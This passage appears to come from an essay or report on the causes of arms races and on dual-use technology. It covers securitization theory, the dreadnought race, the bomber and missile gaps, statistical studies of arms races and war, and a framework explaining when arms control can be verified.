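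Thierry Balzacq, a Belgian political scientist, shifted attention from the speech to its surroundings. His version rests on the audience, on the way speakers and their context depend on each other, and on what he calls, after the philosopher Michel Foucault, the dispositif. This is the arrangement of offices, rules, instruments and routines through which people deal with a threat. An office that a government sets up to assess a rival's missiles will publish an assessment every year, and a sensor that a navy buys to find submarines will report possible submarines, even if nobody makes a dramatic speech. A warning about drones will also have more effect in a country whose neighbour has just used them in a war.

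Balzacq's approach fits the history of American missiles better than the Copenhagen School's, since the "guidance mafia" worked mostly through contracts, conferences and graduate courses. But it is also harder to refute, because almost anything can count as context. Vuori (2025) reports that scholars still disagree over whether to study the causes or the effects of securitization. *Security and the problem of context* (2009) adds the objection that securitization theory fixes the meaning of "security" in advance, although the word may mean different things in different places.

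### The dual-use security dilemma

Amir Lupovici applied securitization to dual-use technologies in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*. He combines Jervis's spiral of insecurity with the Copenhagen School's account of speakers and audiences. People with a public voice, whom he calls enunciators, give particular reasons to see a technology in an opponent's hands as a source of insecurity, and use them to win support for measures against the opponent. The opponent's response makes the first side feel less secure, and the insecurity grows over time. Lupovici considers the idea especially important for cyber technologies.

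Suppose, for example, that firms in state B sell the best software for finding weak points in computer networks, which can help companies repair those points and intruders exploit them. A minister in state A tells parliament that B could use the software to shut down A's power stations. This is true, but it would be true even if B had never thought of doing so. Parliament bans the software and funds a military unit that can break into B's networks. B discovers the unit and recruits one of its own.

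The minister can return to parliament with better evidence, because B now has a unit that could attack A's power stations. The first warning helped create the threat the minister had warned of, even though the minister never needed to lie.

Civilian use makes the first step easier. A speaker warning of a hidden missile has to show that it exists, but one warning of dual-use software can point to a product that B's firms advertise. Only the software's purpose is in dispute, and purposes leave less evidence than hardware does. Civilian use may also help sceptics, who can point out that thousands of banks and hospitals use the software without harm.

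### What speakers stand to gain

Jervis allowed for misperception, but in his account usually no particular person is responsible for the error, and better information should help. In securitization theory, particular people propose the frightening interpretation, argue for it and may benefit when others accept it. Some of them know their claims are false, as in Russia's disinformation campaign about biological laboratories in Ukraine, so correcting them in private would achieve nothing.

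The Copenhagen School offers no theory of why speakers raise alarms. Wæver was wary of explaining alarms by the speakers' motives, although the 1998 book lists the question among those that research on securitization could answer. An account of motives has to come from elsewhere, and the armed services, laboratories and firms that compete for weapons budgets are an obvious place to look.

Suppose that an agency gains 10 if its audience accepts its warning about a rival and loses 20 if the warning later proves false. It will issue the warning only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of being right, so its audience learns something from hearing it. If the agency would lose only 5, it gains by warning whatever it believes, and the warning is no longer evidence about the rival. Agencies often lose little from false alarms about military threats. Secrecy makes the errors hard to expose,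 as with the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and the rival may make the warning come true by arming in response.

However, someone who benefits from a warning can still be right. A firm that sells air defences has an interest in reporting that the enemy is buying bombers, but the report may be true. Those who play down a danger may also have something to protect, such as a trade agreement or a smaller budget. A speaker's interest is only a reason to check the claim against other evidence.

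People who construct threats may not control the results either. Van Rythoven's *The Securitization Dilemma* argues that they also act under uncertainty, and that their failure to recognise this can have tragic consequences. An official who exaggerates a danger to save one programme may find that the public now demands a confrontation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that members of the Copenhagen School had a related fear, that appeals to security could produce excessive and escalating responses outside the limits of law and ordinary politics. Officials who talk of an AI race run a similar risk, because both legislators and rivals hear them.

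### Alarms that fail

Some threats exist whether or not anyone names them. Japanese aircraft sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and they would have done so whatever anyone in Washington had said about Japan. Constructivism would have little value if it denied that such threats exist.

In 1995 Wendt wrote that constructivists accept that there is a world outside our beliefs and that theories must be tested against evidence. His example was Montezuma, the Aztec ruler, who supposedly took the Spanish invaders for gods and suffered disastrously for it. Many historians now doubt the story, but Wendt's point does not depend on it. The Copenhagen School's claim is also compatible with real danger, since it concerns how a danger comes to receive exceptional treatment. A government may fail to act on a genuine threat because nobody has persuaded it to. Calling a threat "constructed"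 therefore does not mean that it is false, although critics and supporters both sometimes write as if it did.

The theory still needs to be falsifiable. If governments responded only to actual danger, they would act on true alarms and ignore false ones, and it would hardly matter who raised them. But audiences have sometimes resisted justified alarms and accepted unjustified ones. Winston Churchill warned for years about German rearmament in the 1930s, and for much of that time the British government did less than he wanted. In 2002 the American government warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Congress authorised war. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

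Iraq also shows that the same claim of a threat can persuade one audience but not another. The United States and its allies made much the same case to the United Nations Security Council, did not win enough support for a resolution authorising force, and invaded anyway. A theorist could count this as a successful securitization because Congress accepted the claim, or as a failed one because the Security Council did not. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* identifies the audience as the part of the theory most in need of development. Researchers who choose the audience after the event can always find one that fits the outcome, so they need to decide beforehand whose refusal would count as failure.

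The reasons for a refusal can be unclear too. French and German leaders may have doubted the evidence, or they may have believed much of it and thought war was a bad remedy. A researcher could not tell from a vote alone which was nearer the truth, and would need private papers.

Another test is whether the alarm came before the decision to build, as it should if it caused the build-up. Evangelista found that in American procurement the foreign threat came after the decision. In such cases the alarm may explain why Congress paid for the weapon, but it does not explain why anyone wanted it. Securitization probably explains the size and speed of a programme more often than its origin.

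Wendt's larger claim is harder to test, because friendship and interest usually go together. A realist can say that the United States tolerates British warheads because the two countries faced the same enemy, and that their friendship is only a by-product of power. Wendt asked in 1992 whether NATO's members would become suspicious of each other once the Soviet threat was gone. He answered that they need not, if they had other reasons to identify with each other's security. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, and its members did not go back to arming against each other. This favours Wendt, though not decisively, since the United States also continued to protect the alliance. He also thinks it implausible that a balance of forces explains the peace between Norway and Sweden or between Nigeria and Benin.

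The contrast between British and North Korean weapons therefore seems sound, but it is an extreme case. Most rivals are neither old allies nor declared enemies, and their weapons and conduct can be read in more than one way. Speakers have the most influence in these cases. When the evidence is plain, as it was after Pearl Harbor, people with very different interests reach the same conclusion, so studying their speeches adds little.

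### Uncertainty as a house with many rooms

Even if every speaker were honest, governments could not be sure of each other. Booth and Wheeler regard this uncertainty as inescapable, but they describe it as "a house in which there are many rooms", some much safer to live in than others. France cannot be certain what Germany will want in fifty years, but it does not have to plan for a war with Germany as India does with Pakistan.

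They describe three attitudes to the security dilemma. Fatalists think states can never escape competition. Mitigators think states can dampen it for a time through agreements, shared rules and openness about their forces. Transcenders think people made the present order and could, with great difficulty, build one based on trust.

Booth and Wheeler say that once a government has decided that its rival is definitely a threat, it no longer faces a security dilemma but a strategic challenge. If the decision was mistaken and the government responds with force or threats, both sides become less secure although neither wanted it, which Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox. A speaker who convinces a government that its rival is a threat therefore settles a question that the evidence may have left open. Booth and Wheeler think a government should keep asking whether its interpretation was right.

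The fatalist attitude makes this difficult. Booth and Wheeler cite a 2006 article on dual-use space technology in which Bruce Blair and Chen Yali wrote that China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts that it could not adapt the technology to threaten the United States. A rival's behaviour cannot change the conclusions of analysts who consider only what is possible.

Booth and Wheeler's remedy is "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that fear may lie behind a rival's military preparations, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. Their main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who came to understand how Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to remove the most threatening of them. Wendt uses the same example, but agrees with Mearsheimer that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety. In the stag hunt, those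 weapons made the outcome of refraining alone less terrible. A leader without them might have understood Western fears just as well but been unable to act on that understanding.

States are safest in a security community, a group whose members expect to settle all their disputes peacefully. Booth and Wheeler's example is the European Union, whose members do not target each other and for whom war with each other has become practically unthinkable. France's nuclear weapons do not lead Germany to build its own. Realists can reply that western Europe learned these habits under American protection, which removed the usual reason for states to suspect each other. This reply is partly persuasive, but the habits have lasted long enough that protection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

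Uncertainty can itself become an argument for weapons. When Tony Blair, then British prime minister, proposed renewing the Trident nuclear missile system in December 2006, he said that "the one certain thing about our world today is uncertainty". Booth and Wheeler point out that Britain was among the most territorially secure states in the world, and that Blair wanted it to remain a nuclear power for at least another 50 years. Because his argument did not depend on any particular rival, no other state could have answered it by disarming or showing restraint.

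## Do states arm because their rivals do?

If most governments reasoned as Blair did about Trident, a rival's decision to build weapons or give them up would have little effect on a country's own arsenal. The four accounts lead to different expectations about this effect.

| Account | Who moves first | If the rival holds back | If the rival disappears | Do states without rivals build the weapon? |
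|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Whichever state feels less safe, and its rival follows | The state slows down once it believes the restraint is real | Building stops or falls sharply | No |
| Technological determinism | The state whose industry is ready first, and others follow as theirs catches up | Little changes | Little changes | Yes, once they can afford it |
| Constructed insecurity | The state where speakers first win over their audience | It depends on whether speakers present the restraint as sincere or as a trick | Building falls unless speakers establish a new threat | Only if someone persuades people that they have an enemy |
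| Institutions and interests | The state whose services, laboratories or firms most want the weapon, perhaps before there is a threat | Building continues with a new justification | Building continues with a new justification, though money is harder to get | Yes, if the weapon has strong supporters at home |

The entries for determinism describe its strict form. In Dafoe's version, competition spreads weapons, so states without rivals would build them late or in small numbers. Constructed insecurity is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because a researcher can nearly always find an alarming speech that came before a build-up.

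### The dreadnought race

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship look out of date, including the many on which Britain's lead depended. Germany had been building a battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would rather make concessions than risk fighting it.

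The table gives the number of dreadnoughts in each year's naval programme. It includes battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour and more speed, and leaves out three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
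| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 26 |

Britain reacted to Germany much more than Germany reacted to Britain. In 1908 the British government, which wanted money for social reform, ordered only two ships. Germany did not slow down in return. It had just amended its navy law to order four ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. British ministers then warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and crowds demanded eight new ships. The government ordered eight, while Germany kept to its planned four a year.

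The alarm of 1909 was exaggerated, since Germany had only nine dreadnoughts in service by the end of March 1912. Some of the reports that German factories were secretly stockpiling guns and turrets had come from H. H. Mulliner, managing director of a British arms firm that wanted naval orders. But Germany had doubled its yearly orders since 1906, so the British government had reason to worry even without his reports.

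In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin to discuss a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany was at war on the continent. Britain offered only a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because it feared losing France as a partner. Tirpitz and the Kaiser would not give up a new amendment to the naval law that added three ships, and the talks failed.

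In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, told Parliament how Britain would respond to German shipbuilding. He said Germany would order three ships in 1913 and Britain would therefore order five. If Germany ordered none, Britain would order none either. Germany turned down this "naval holiday", and in 1913 it ordered three ships and Britain ordered five. Governments seldom announce their reaction to a rival so exactly, or then follow it so closely.

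Churchill's offer shows that British building depended on Germany's, which fits the security dilemma. Germany's behavior fits less well. Its leaders wanted the fleet partly to extract political concessions, which makes Germany look more like a revisionist state in this contest than a frightened one. German building did slow after 1911, but the old naval law had already scheduled the reduction, and the army needed the money because Germany was increasingly worried about France and Russia.

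Technology explains the type of ship that navies built better than it explains how many they built. The US Congress authorised two battleships with a single calibre of heavy gun in March 1905. Japan began building one in May, although a shortage of guns and money forced it to accept a mixed armament, and Britain began Dreadnought in October. Three navies had therefore reached much the same design at about the same time. Afterwards even countries with few naval enemies wanted dreadnoughts. Spain ordered three small ones. Brazil also ordered some, and Argentina and Chile did so in response, which started a smaller race in South America. Comparing Spain's three ships with Britain's 39 suggests that a modern navy would buy a few dreadnoughts for prestige or caution, but would buy dozens only if it had a rival.

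The United States ordered more than a dozen dreadnoughts before 1914, but Britain did not order more in response. Wendt could cite this as a case in which Britain's friendship with a country determined whether it saw that country's battleships as a threat. Geography also made the American fleet less threatening, since it was across an ocean and the German fleet was based a day's sailing from the English coast.

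In June 1919, German crews sank most of their fleet at Scapa Flow, the Scottish anchorage where Britain was holding it. Britain began no new capital ships for the next three years. It did order four very large battlecruisers in 1921, when the United States and Japan were building rapidly, but cancelled them after the 1922 treaty limited all three navies. The pause fits the security dilemma. The 1921 orders fit it too if Britain truly feared being overtaken, but an admiralty that simply wanted ships would also have welcomed the American and Japanese building, because it had lost the German fleet as its best reason for them.

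### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the dreadnought race, Britain could count the ships on German slipways, although it misjudged how fast they would be finished. The United States could see very little of what the Soviet Union was building in the 1950s.

At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew a small number of new long-range bombers past the crowd more than once, and foreign observers counted far more aircraft than there were. American forecasters came to predict that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first secretary of the US Air Force, held hearings in 1956 at which Air Force generals warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. By 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200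 heavy bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone.

Fear of a "missile gap" followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when the United States would have 70. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

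American officials never agreed on the numbers. In August 1960 they made separate forecasts for the middle of 1961.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force forecast | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 |
| US Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
| Joint American estimate after satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, according to later research | About 4 |

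The forecasters of Soviet missile numbers had largely the same evidence. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built in reply, gave the highest figure, and the two services that competed with it for money gave the lowest. Honest analysts could have disagreed this much with so few photographs, but their errors were unlikely to match their services' budget interests by chance. All the forecasts were too high, including those from services with nothing to gain, which suggests that fear and Soviet secrecy inflated the numbers as well.

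The Soviet Union had in effect held back, by building few bombers and hardly any of its clumsy first missile. The United States did not know this, so it did not slow down. Even after the photographs of 1961 showed it, the Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines. Civilian officials did restrain the Air Force, which had wanted several times as many Minutemen, but most of the missiles were built after the threat that had justified the programme was gone.

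The Soviet Union then carried out the missile buildup that American alarmists had said was already under way, expanding its force through the 1960s and overtaking the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. This fits Evangelista's finding that the Soviet side usually reacted. In Lupovici's terms, the Americans' early warnings had helped produce the threat they described.

### Two centuries of adopted technology

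Historians chose the pairs of states in both cases because they raced. A test of whether competition generally spreads technology must also include quiet periods and states without rivals. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad compiled such evidence for twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity. They recorded how many units of each technology nearly 160 countries had per head in each year from 1820 to 2008, which gave them 90,794 observations of year-to-year change. They stopped tracking a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not seem to be falling behind.

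They measured international competition by how evenly power was spread among states. They averaged each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use, then combined the squares of these averages into a score that is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. A lower score means more competition. In a world of 100 states, the score would be about 0.30 if ten states held a tenth each and about 0.70 if two held half each. The actual scores were between 0.22 and 0.42.

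In the model, an even spread of power should matter because states fight only over disputes that either side might win. Suppose the harm from conflict itself equals 30 per cent of what a state would lose by defeat. Each side will then stand firm only if it has at least a 30 per cent chance of winning. If better technology raises one state's chance from 60 to 75 per cent, its rival is left with 25 per cent and backs down. The same technology would make no difference against a rival so weak that it would have backed down anyway. Close contests are more common when power is evenly spread, so governments value technology more and become more willing to overrule the industries and landowners who oppose it.

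Milner and Solstad found a large effect. When the score fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption sped up from an average of 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over twenty years, use per head would grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the slower rate and about three times at the faster one. The change was bigger than those associated with democracy, civil war or war between states. It appeared among major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe. It was about 20 per cent larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

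In a Granger test, past levels of concentration helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict later concentration. The test shows the order of events but does not rule out some other cause of both.

Sweden's railways illustrate the mechanism. By 1853 its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and one opponent argued that they might spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and an alliance that included Britain and France. Although the fighting was more than a thousand miles away, Sweden soon approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Military writers had known for decades that trains could carry troops, so a new discovery does not explain the change. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government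 revenue.

These results count against strict determinism, because the same inventions spread faster or slower depending on politics. They held when Milner and Solstad controlled for the pace of invention. For the twenty technologies, however, they found no link between competition and invention itself. Engineering may therefore set the order in which technologies become available, and rivalry may affect how quickly governments adopt them.

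Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism has the most support, since competition seems to have pushed many different societies towards the same technologies. The evidence does not show whether this happened because governments were afraid, as Milner and Solstad suppose, or because those that refused the technologies lost out. Domestic interests often promoted new technology in American missile programmes, whereas in Milner and Solstad's account they mostly obstruct it until a foreign threat weakens them.

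The study is weaker evidence about arms races between particular states. It measures competition across the whole world, so a country's score for the year is the same whether its neighbours are friends or enemies. Milner and Solstad included a separate measure of military spending by a country's neighbours and by the great powers. A typical rise in that measure was associated with adoption only a few tenths of a percentage point faster, compared with 1.3 points for the worldwide measure. The technologies they studied are also things like tractors and telephones, and navies may choose battleships differently.

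The worldwide measure explains when technology spread better than where. On its own it accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the yearly global average, but the model for individual countries and technologies explains only 9 per cent, even with the other factors included. Because the distribution of power changes slowly, the 188 years of data contain only a few separate periods of high or low competition, including the two world wars. Something else that changed over the same periods could account for part of the result.

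### Do rivals' budgets move together?

Economists have tried to test the effect of rivalry directly by fitting versions of Richardson's equations to the military budgets of pairs of states. If states respond to each other, one state's spending should help predict changes in the other's.

The evidence that states arm in response to their rivals is weaker than the popular idea of an arms race suggests. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found this pattern, but even there it disappeared when the political scientist Ido Oren accounted for the hostility between the two countries in 1994. Researchers have repeatedly looked for a race between Greece and Turkey without finding a clear one. For the United States and the Soviet Union, the answer depends on how researchers set up their equations.

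Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, surveyed the difficulties. One is identification, or telling whose behaviour caused whose. If two rivals both raise spending by 8 per cent in the same year, A may be following B, B may be following A, or both may be responding to a war nearby. Expectations are another difficulty, because a state that arms against a forecast of its rival's weapons, as Thee described, will seem to have moved first. The relationship can also change, for example when a new government comes to power, so an equation that fits one decade may fail in the next.

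The data are poor too. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Arms*, warn that missing figures and measurement errors in military spending threaten the validity of earlier findings, and have built a new dataset that fills the gaps with estimates. Even with better figures, total spending can hide a reaction. If a state responds to its rival's bombers by moving money from tanks to air defence, its total budget does not change. Churchill's promise to answer three ships with five would also be easy to miss in the total defence budgets of Britain and Germany. A weak link between budgets is therefore only modest evidence against the security dilemma.

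### Do arms races lead to war?

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made the First World War inevitable. The Second World War seemed to support the opposite view. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes that war to the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

In 1979, Wallace compared statistically how often serious disputes between states ended in war with and without an arms race beforehand. His strict definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides. Other researchers repeated the comparison with different rules.

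| Data | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Paul Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Susan Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Recent data on confrontations between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result was so striking partly because of how he counted wars and measured arms races. He treated the world wars as many separate wars between pairs of states. If three allies fight three others, this method counts nine wars, and if all six had been arming, it counts nine arms races that led to war. His index also multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending. Two states whose spending grew at 10 per cent each would score 100, but so would a pair growing at 25 per cent and an ordinary 4 per cent. Diehl could not reproduce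 Wallace's index. With stricter rules, he found a difference in how often disputes with and without arms races led to war, but one that size would appear by chance about three times in ten even if arms races had no connection with war.

Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* tested several combinations of arms-race measures and sets of disputes, and found a positive, statistically significant link between arms races and war in all of them. Removing disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The recent data show the same pattern, although their coding of military build-ups is still provisional. On these figures, disputes that follow an arms race are about three times as likely as others to become wars, but roughly three-quarters of them do not.

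Even a reliable link between arms races and war would not show that the weapons caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that expect to fight over a province have reason both to arm and to go to war, even if arming makes neither more likely to attack. For this reason, many researchers now look for arms races inside existing rivalries. But Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023) object that rivalry alone does not explain how two states' build-ups turned into a race. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude from this literature that arms races do not reliably cause war. The danger depends on rivalry, on the offence-defence balance, and on whether the two sides are reacting to each other or only modernising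 in parallel.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), the most recent large study, covers military spending in general. Using data on 161 countries over 75 years, it found that countries that raised their spending were no more likely to be in conflict in the next few years. A 12 per cent rise was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years observed. The true reduction may be larger, because countries that expect a war tend to arm beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is.

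Most of that fall came from fewer civil wars, so it supports the view that arms deter less than it first seems to. For conflicts between states, the country-level data showed no clear effect. When Benmelech and Monteiro studied pairs of states, they found a reduction in conflict only if they also counted indirect conflicts, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, and that sample contained just 61 conflicts. More spending went with less conflict in democracies and slightly more conflict in autocracies. None of this contradicts Sample, because a country can raise its budget without being in a race, and the study does not compare races with one-sided build-ups.

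Istomin (2022), in *Innovation Mirage*, explains the link between arms races and war through technological change. New weapons make it harder to judge who is stronger. One side may overrate its new equipment, while another may fear it must fight before its rival's weapons are ready. Istomin reports that significant technological change preceded every large-scale military clash in Europe from the late eighteenth to the mid-twentieth century. If so, new technology could cause both the arms races and the wars. But armies in that period adopted something new in most decades, so it would be hard to find a war that did not follow an innovation.

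Much of the evidence on arms races is old because, as Coe and Dalton (2023) point out, scholars largely neglected the subject apart from a surge of interest during the Cold War.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Fear, technical opportunity and lobbying tend to rise together. In the autumn of 1957, Sputnik showed Americans that their rival was ahead and that a rocket could reach another continent. It also gave missile-makers and the Air Force their strongest argument yet for funding. Because all three rose at once, it is hard to tell from this case alone which mattered most.

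Suppose a state orders ten missiles a year in five quiet years, when fear, lobbying and pressure from laboratories are all low, and 40 a year in five tense years, when all three are high. The extra 30 missiles might be due entirely to fear, entirely to lobbying, or equally to all three. Each explanation fits the ten years perfectly, and another decade of the same pattern would not show which is right. The historian needs a year in which one pressure changes and the others do not. If fear falls while the laboratories and lobbyists carry on as before, and orders drop only from 40 to 30, then fear accounted for about ten of the extra missiles.

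One cause can also set off another, as when the Air Force's forecasts spread fear, so asking how much each contributes is partly misguided. Removing one would eventually weaken the others.

Occasionally a state's estimate of its rival's weapons changes while its own technology and institutions stay nearly the same. In September 1961 the United States learned that there was no missile gap, but it kept building missiles. Its technology, Air Force and manufacturers had not changed, so the continued buildup could reflect institutional interests. It could also reflect the Berlin crisis, in which American and Soviet troops might have fought. The East German government had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, and that autumn Americans had more reason to fear the Soviet Union even though they had less reason to fear its missiles.

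## Does dual use make rivals' intentions unreadable?

In 1961, American analysts learned from satellite photographs roughly how few missile launch sites the Soviet Union had. It was harder to tell what a particular rocket was for, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets to carry warheads and launch satellites. Outsiders can often see a dual-use technology clearly and still not know how its owner intends to use it.

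Supporters of each account of arms races can cite doubt about rivals' intentions as evidence. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the same computer code can be used to gather intelligence, influence another country's politics or attack its infrastructure, and this overlap makes security dilemmas worse. A technological determinist would point to the civilian market, where competition among manufacturers made small drones cheaper and better after the United States issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006, and armies adopted the improvements. Lupovici would instead ask who had called the drones dangerous.

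All of these arguments treat dual use as a single condition that a technology either has or lacks. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) point out that almost every technology has some civilian use, yet states have agreed to limit warships, aircraft, rockets and nuclear technology. They therefore ask how dual use differs between technologies. They also ask whether a state could tell that a rival was breaking an agreement, and how much it would have to reveal about itself in return. These questions are narrower than whether a state can read its rival's intentions.

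### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

One of Vaynman and Volpe's two variables is military-civilian distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. They judge it by whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, manufacture and deployment, and by how long it would take to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, but an outsider has no such clues with a germ, which is microscopic.

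The other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when each additional unit is cheap and the technology has many uses. Nuclear technology is very important but has few uses, so its integration is low. Integration can also differ between the military and civilian sectors. For example, armies use artillery everywhere, while civilians use it mainly to set off avalanches safely.

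If military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs a closer view of its rival to detect cheating, either from better spying or from inspectors on the ground. If the technology is widely integrated, those inspectors will see much that is unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might learn how its advanced power systems work, where the rival could expand production in a war, and which weak points other military drones share. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes the general problem, which is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

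The stag hunt shows how the two problems combine. In the version where attack has the advantage, refraining is worth 4 if the rival also refrains and −2 if it arms, while arming is worth 3 if the rival refrains and 2 if it arms. A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.6 expects 1.6 from refraining and 2.6 from arming, so it arms. If an agreement with inspections raised that chance to 0.9, refraining would be worth 3.4, minus whatever the state loses by letting inspectors see its secrets. The state therefore gains from the agreement if that loss is less than 0.8. For an isolated reactor the loss might be 0.2, and the state signs. For factories that supply half its army the loss might be 1.5, and the state arms even though it would prefer mutual restraint. If the weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology, satellites alone might raise the chance to 0.9, and the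 state would lose nothing.

Vaynman and Volpe derive four zones from the two variables.

| | Few uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Permissive zone: the best prospects for agreement | Disclosure zone: agreement is possible if it protects secrets, for example by relying on each side's own intelligence or restricting inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Detection zone: agreement is possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections but cannot afford what inspectors would see |

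### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, since the Industrial Revolution. They started from existing lists of military technologies and checked their own list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. Five had changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, which made 29 episodes. Following a written codebook, they scored each episode high or low for distinguishability, and separately for military and civilian integration. They then examined agreements and failed negotiations to see whether states had faced the problems the theory predicts.

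The table gives their verdicts, which *Dual Use Deception* lists episode by episode.

| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate support | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Detection | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 23 | 1 | 5 |

Most conventional weapons fall in the disclosure zone. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because the great powers' intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its guns, armour and engines. Tanks and combat aircraft are also easy to recognise but smaller and easier to hide, so the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections, with limits on time and place. In the three neutral episodes, the winners of wars restricted airships, railcars and torpedoes in defeated countries, which had little choice about revealing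 their secrets. After the First World War the Allies sent inspectors into German factories, where many machines could make either civilian or military goods, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

Nuclear technology is the main example in the detection zone. A plant that enriches uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent needed for most power stations can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty left states without nuclear weapons free to produce such material if international inspectors could check what they did with it. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they mentioned no danger to their armed forces, and they recognised that inspections of this dual-use industry would let Moscow see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

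The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement directly limiting weapons in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. Russia repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament at the United Nations, and the United States opposed it. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Drones were almost entirely military until 2006, but once farmers, builders and film crews could buy them, the restrictions covered a shrinking share of the market. By 2012 they applied to only 7 per cent of drone systems, and states agreed to no new limits.

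### Rockets that came to look different

In the early 1960s both superpowers still reached space on converted missiles. The first American astronauts to orbit the Earth rode a modified Atlas, an intercontinental missile. American intelligence agencies reported in a 1962 estimate that they had identified the main Soviet launch facilities, but that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and sites.

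In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. As Vaynman and Volpe describe the plan, each side would declare the factories that built missiles and space rockets, announce every launch, and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. It would also explain what each space rocket was for, so that neither side could stockpile space rockets and later convert them into missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

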